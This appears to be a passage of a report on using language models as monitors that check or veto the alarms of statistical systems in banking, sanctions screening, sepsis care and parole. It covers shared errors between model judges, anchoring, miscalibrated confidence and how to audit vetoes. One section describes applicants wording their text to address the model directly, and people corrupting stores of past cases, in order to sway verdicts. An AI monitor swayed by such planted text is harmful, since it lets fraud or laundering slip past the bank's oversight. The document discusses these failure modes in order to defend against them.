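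In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) measured this overlap between two cheap classifiers and several language models when grading essays, chatbot replies and other texts. On the errors that one classifier, Jev, made with the most confidence, the language models gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. Passing the cases where Jev had low confidence to a language model therefore gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. More reasoning and more expensive language models made little difference.

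A scorecard probably shares fewer errors with a language model than these classifiers do. One of them, Perplexity's Decider, is itself a retrained language model. Some of the shared "errors" may also come from human graders following unwritten conventions.

The overlap is a more direct worry when one language model checks another, as at OpenSanctions. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten language-model judges, so the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. This figure comes from a standard formula, n / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.21), whose result stays below 4.8 however many judges are added. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the correlation is substantially higher among accurate models and among models from the same developer. A bank that upgrades both its checking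 models may therefore make them more accurate but less independent.

Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes. A bank can draw these from past cases whose outcomes it knows, as long as they include some that the trusted model got wrong.

### Scores and past decisions as anchors

A monitor may also repeat the trusted model's errors because it sees the trusted model's score. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight language models grade the same 20 texts from 0 to 5, with or without a note that gave an earlier score. The earlier score was a random number below the pass mark of 4, so it contained no information about the text. Seven models gave lower grades with the note. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points.

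In a second test, on a company's own data with human labels, a note with a wrong label blocked 48% of error corrections and turned 10% of correct judgements into wrong ones. Neither a warning to disregard the note nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the overall effect on grades. (The note also described the text as a revision, so the score may not explain all of the effect, and newer models may resist it better.)

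A real risk score isn't random, though, and a monitor that ignores it wastes evidence. Sharma's agent gave the score too little weight. It seems safer to have the monitor assess the file without seeing the score, then have ordinary code combine its assessment with the score, as the sepsis system does.

Past cases can also anchor a model's judgement. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models borderline refund, warranty and claim requests, along with three similar past cases. Changing only the recorded decisions on those cases from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 39 percentage points. Telling the model not to rely on recorded decisions reduced the effect only to 29 points.

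The largest OpenAI and Anthropic models did not follow the decisions recorded for past cases, but the facts of those cases affected all six models from these companies. They judged a new claim to be weaker when the past claims were strong. DeepSeek's model did the same with a guest whose hot water ran out after ten minutes. It approved a refund in none of six attempts when the past cases involved much worse failures, and in all six when they involved weak claims.

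Similar cases were part of the evidence that improved the anti-laundering system, so they should be kept. But a wrong decision in the bank's records can be repeated on new alerts, and an alert may look harmless only because the search returned worse cases. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that human judges' assessments also move towards a risk score they have seen, so an officer who settles disagreements between the models should form a view of the file before seeing either verdict.

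### Confidence that tracks accuracy

Some designs let the monitor act only when it reports high confidence, and pass doubtful cases to a person. This works only if the reported confidence tracks accuracy. In the stroke study, Liu and Yang asked GPT-6 Astra for the probability that each unexpected relationship would hold in later patients. When a relationship that held was paired with one that failed, the one that held had received the higher probability in only 66% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, was 0.30, worse than the 0.25 that answering "50%" every time would have scored.

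The monitor's judgement is especially risky to trust on unfamiliar cases. In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026), the researcher Maximin Lange describes language models that gave the same numeric confidence for patients outside their tested range as for textbook cases. Some trusted models already avoid scoring unfamiliar cases. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues designed COMPOSER, the sepsis model in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (2021), to mark such patients as indeterminate.

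An institution can correct confidence figures that are predictably wrong. If vetoes to which the monitor assigns 95% confidence are right 80% of the time, code can replace the 95% with 80%. The correction fails when nearly every answer has the same figure, as with the sanctions scores near 0 and 100, and it doesn't protect against errors on kinds of cases that the test left out.

It may be more useful for a monitor to ask for missing information than to state how confident it is. For example, a loan officer can act on a request for a missing pay slip, but "70% confident" doesn't give them anything to do. Lange's team raised the rate at which one model asked an appropriate clarifying question from under 8% to 97%, though only on written case descriptions.

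### Stable verdicts

If a monitor changes its verdict when someone rewords the instructions without changing their meaning, one of the two verdicts is wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that such contradictions reveal errors without outcome data. Suppose a bank's monitor judges 1,000 alarms under two equivalent wordings, and the verdicts differ on 80. At least 80 of the 2,000 verdicts are then wrong, so the average error rate across the two wordings is at least 4%.

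Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, as when GPT-6 Astra missed the same flaw in all three audits of one stroke model.

Small models can be very unstable. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, had four models that ran on a laptop check 49 annotated examples against criteria such as data protection. The models agreed with the annotations 52–69% of the time, and changing the order of the questions lowered one model's agreement by up to 25 percentage points. Larger models should do better, but a bank that won't send customer data to an outside supplier may well choose a small one.

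The monitor's verdicts can also change when the model changes. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, warn that a hospital may not know when a supplier updates a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The new version can do worse at the task, as three newer models did on Coinbase's payments. An institution needs a fixed set of past cases with known answers, and should test the model on them on a schedule as well as after each announced update.

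### Text from people with something to gain

Some of the text a monitor processes comes from the people it is checking. Loan applicants write letters, customers choose payment references, and prisoners speak at hearings that are transcribed. Some of them will word that text to influence the verdict, by slanting the facts or by addressing the language model directly. A formula with four numeric inputs leaves much less room for this, although criminals also game formulas, for example by keeping cash deposits below the reporting limit.

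The success with sepsis notes is weak evidence that a monitor would work at a bank, because doctors, unlike fraudsters, have no reason to mislead it. Gabani found that studies of fraud largely omit adversarial tests, so most of them don't show whether a monitor can withstand deception. Yao and colleagues add that people can deliberately corrupt a store of past cases.

A bank can protect itself mainly by limiting what such text can achieve. Someone who wants to escape attention gains from a veto, so the bank can require every veto to rest on a fact from a source outside the customer's control, such as the bank's transaction records or an official register, and have code confirm the fact. The customer's text could then lead the monitor to add an alarm but never to cancel one. This doesn't protect a customer from text that someone else writes, such as a payment reference intended to make the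 recipient look suspicious, so a person should review added alarms before the bank acts on them.

### Wrong vetoes stay hidden

Each of these conditions is easier to check when outcomes are known, but a veto tends to prevent the bank from learning them. Staff rarely investigate an alarm that the monitor has cancelled, so if the veto was wrong, nobody records it. The invented bank's reports would show a queue 77% shorter, with 16% of its alarms correct instead of 3.9%. If the monitor had vetoed 140 frauds instead of 40, the reports would look almost as good, with 14% of alarms correct.

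Some wrong vetoes come to light because fraud victims complain or septic patients get worse. Money laundering rarely comes to light, and in parole no one can observe what a person kept in prison would have done if released. The risk model in UC Davis Health's *Artificial intelligence could aid in evaluating parole decisions* (2023), for example, could learn only from the 4,168 people in its data who had left prison.

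The gap can also widen over time. If a bank retrains its models only on alarms that staff investigated, the training data will not include frauds whose alarms the monitor vetoed, so the next version cannot learn from them.

Shadow running avoids the problem while it lasts, because staff still investigate every alarm. Measuring a 5% loss of correct alarms to within about 2.5 percentage points takes about 300 correct alarms. Only 3.9% of the invented bank's alarms are correct, so the bank would have to run the monitor on about 7,800 alarms. This adds no reviews, since staff would have investigated those alarms anyway, but the monitor saves no work during the shadow run.

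Once the vetoes take effect, the bank can investigate a random sample of them. With $20 reviews and $2,000 frauds, at most 1% of vetoes can be wrong under the break-even rule. If the bank investigates 300 vetoes and finds none wrong, it can be about 95% confident that the monitor's error rate is within that limit. But the invented monitor, whose vetoes are wrong only 0.25% of the time, would fail this test about half the time.

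A better test is to investigate 1,000 vetoes and pass the monitor if no more than four were wrong. A monitor whose vetoes were wrong 1% of the time would pass only about 3% of the time, and the invented monitor would pass about 89% of the time. The test costs $20,000, and the vetoes save $320,000. Code should pick the sample, and the investigators should not know which alarms the monitor vetoed.

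Random checks are impractical when the bank can tolerate almost no misses. If a sanctions monitor is allowed at most one wrong veto in 8,000, the bank would have to investigate about 24,000 vetoes without finding an error to confirm that the monitor meets this limit. The bank can instead add known positives to the queue, such as altered names of listed people. If the monitor clears none of 300, its miss rate on names like these is probably below 1%. This falls far short of proving a standard as strict as one in 8,000, but the bank can run the test without waiting for real sanctioned customers.

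Seeding tests only the kinds of case that staff think of. It can also flatter the monitor if the seeds are too easy.

### Why not let the monitor decide?

The argument for dropping a scorecard when its monitor is good enough to overrule it depends on two assumptions: that only the more accurate of two models can usefully correct the other, and that the more accurate model should make the decisions.

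A monitor that is less accurate overall than the statistical system can still help if it chooses its overrides well, as the parole example showed. An institution should therefore compare the two models on the cases where they disagree.

Sometimes that comparison supports the objection. In the sanctions study, the cascade was no more accurate than the language models alone, so the fuzzy matcher's only benefit was speed. Rao and Callison-Burch likewise conclude that cascades mainly save money.

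As well as accuracy, another reason to leave the decision with the simple model is that it limits the harm a faulty monitor can do. Suppose a new version of the monitor starts to misjudge one group of customers. If the monitor makes the decisions, every customer in that group may suffer, whereas if it can only refer cases to staff, the main harm is extra reviews, provided that staff don't simply follow the monitor. The bank can also switch the monitor off and fall back on the scorecard.

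A fallback works only if the institution maintains it. Without its monitor, the invented bank's queue would grow from 4,756 alarms to 20,780. If the bank had cut its review team to fit the shorter queue, the team could review less than a quarter of the alarms. Kellogg and colleagues warn that health workers who rely on language models can lose skills, which makes it hard to take a failing model offline. They recommend that professionals regularly practise important tasks without AI.

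The case for keeping the simple model in charge weakens as monitors improve. If larger studies confirm that GPT-5 predicts rearrest better than a statistical model, a parole board that sticks to its formula will knowingly keep some people in prison whom it would have released using the better predictions. Laqueur and Copus point out that statistical methods have limited accuracy where outcome data are scarce. Replacing the statistical model is most attractive in those cases, but the lack of data also makes it hard to prove that the new model is better.

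When an institution has data on many outcomes, it can build the monitor's correct judgements into the trusted model, much as the Coinbase study turned a language model's proposals into tested rules.

### Who watches the monitor?

Another objection is that any checker that can make mistakes needs its own checker. If only an equally capable model can check a capable one, the chain of checkers either never ends or ends with an opaque model that nobody checks.

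But much simpler tools can catch many of a capable model's errors. Ordinary code can confirm that a cited payment exists, and Liu and Yang's program tested GPT-6 Astra's reports with no medical knowledge beyond a list of risk factors. A fallible monitor needs oversight, but the final check can be recorded outcomes instead of another judge. An analyst who knows how 1,000 randomly chosen vetoes turned out can count how many were wrong without understanding how the monitor works.

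If another language model is added as a monitor, it needs checking too. When clinicians use AI to check AI, Lange says, "the field ends up cross-checking hallucinations rather than catching them". Kellogg and colleagues propose that language models screen outputs frequently and that people review the cases they flag. They accept that the screening models also need validation and oversight. People would also have to review a random sample of the unflagged cases to find errors the screening missed.

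This answer depends on getting outcomes that are timely and can be trusted. In money laundering cases, the final outcome is usually an investigator's opinion. In lending, the outcomes may come too late. If a lender needs two years to learn whether the loans its monitor approved are repaid, and the supplier replaces the model every six months, the lender will always be measuring a model it no longer uses. It could keep an old version running on its own computers and give up the improvements in newer versions. Otherwise, it should limit the monitor to findings that staff can confirm the same day, such as a wrong start date on a loan application.
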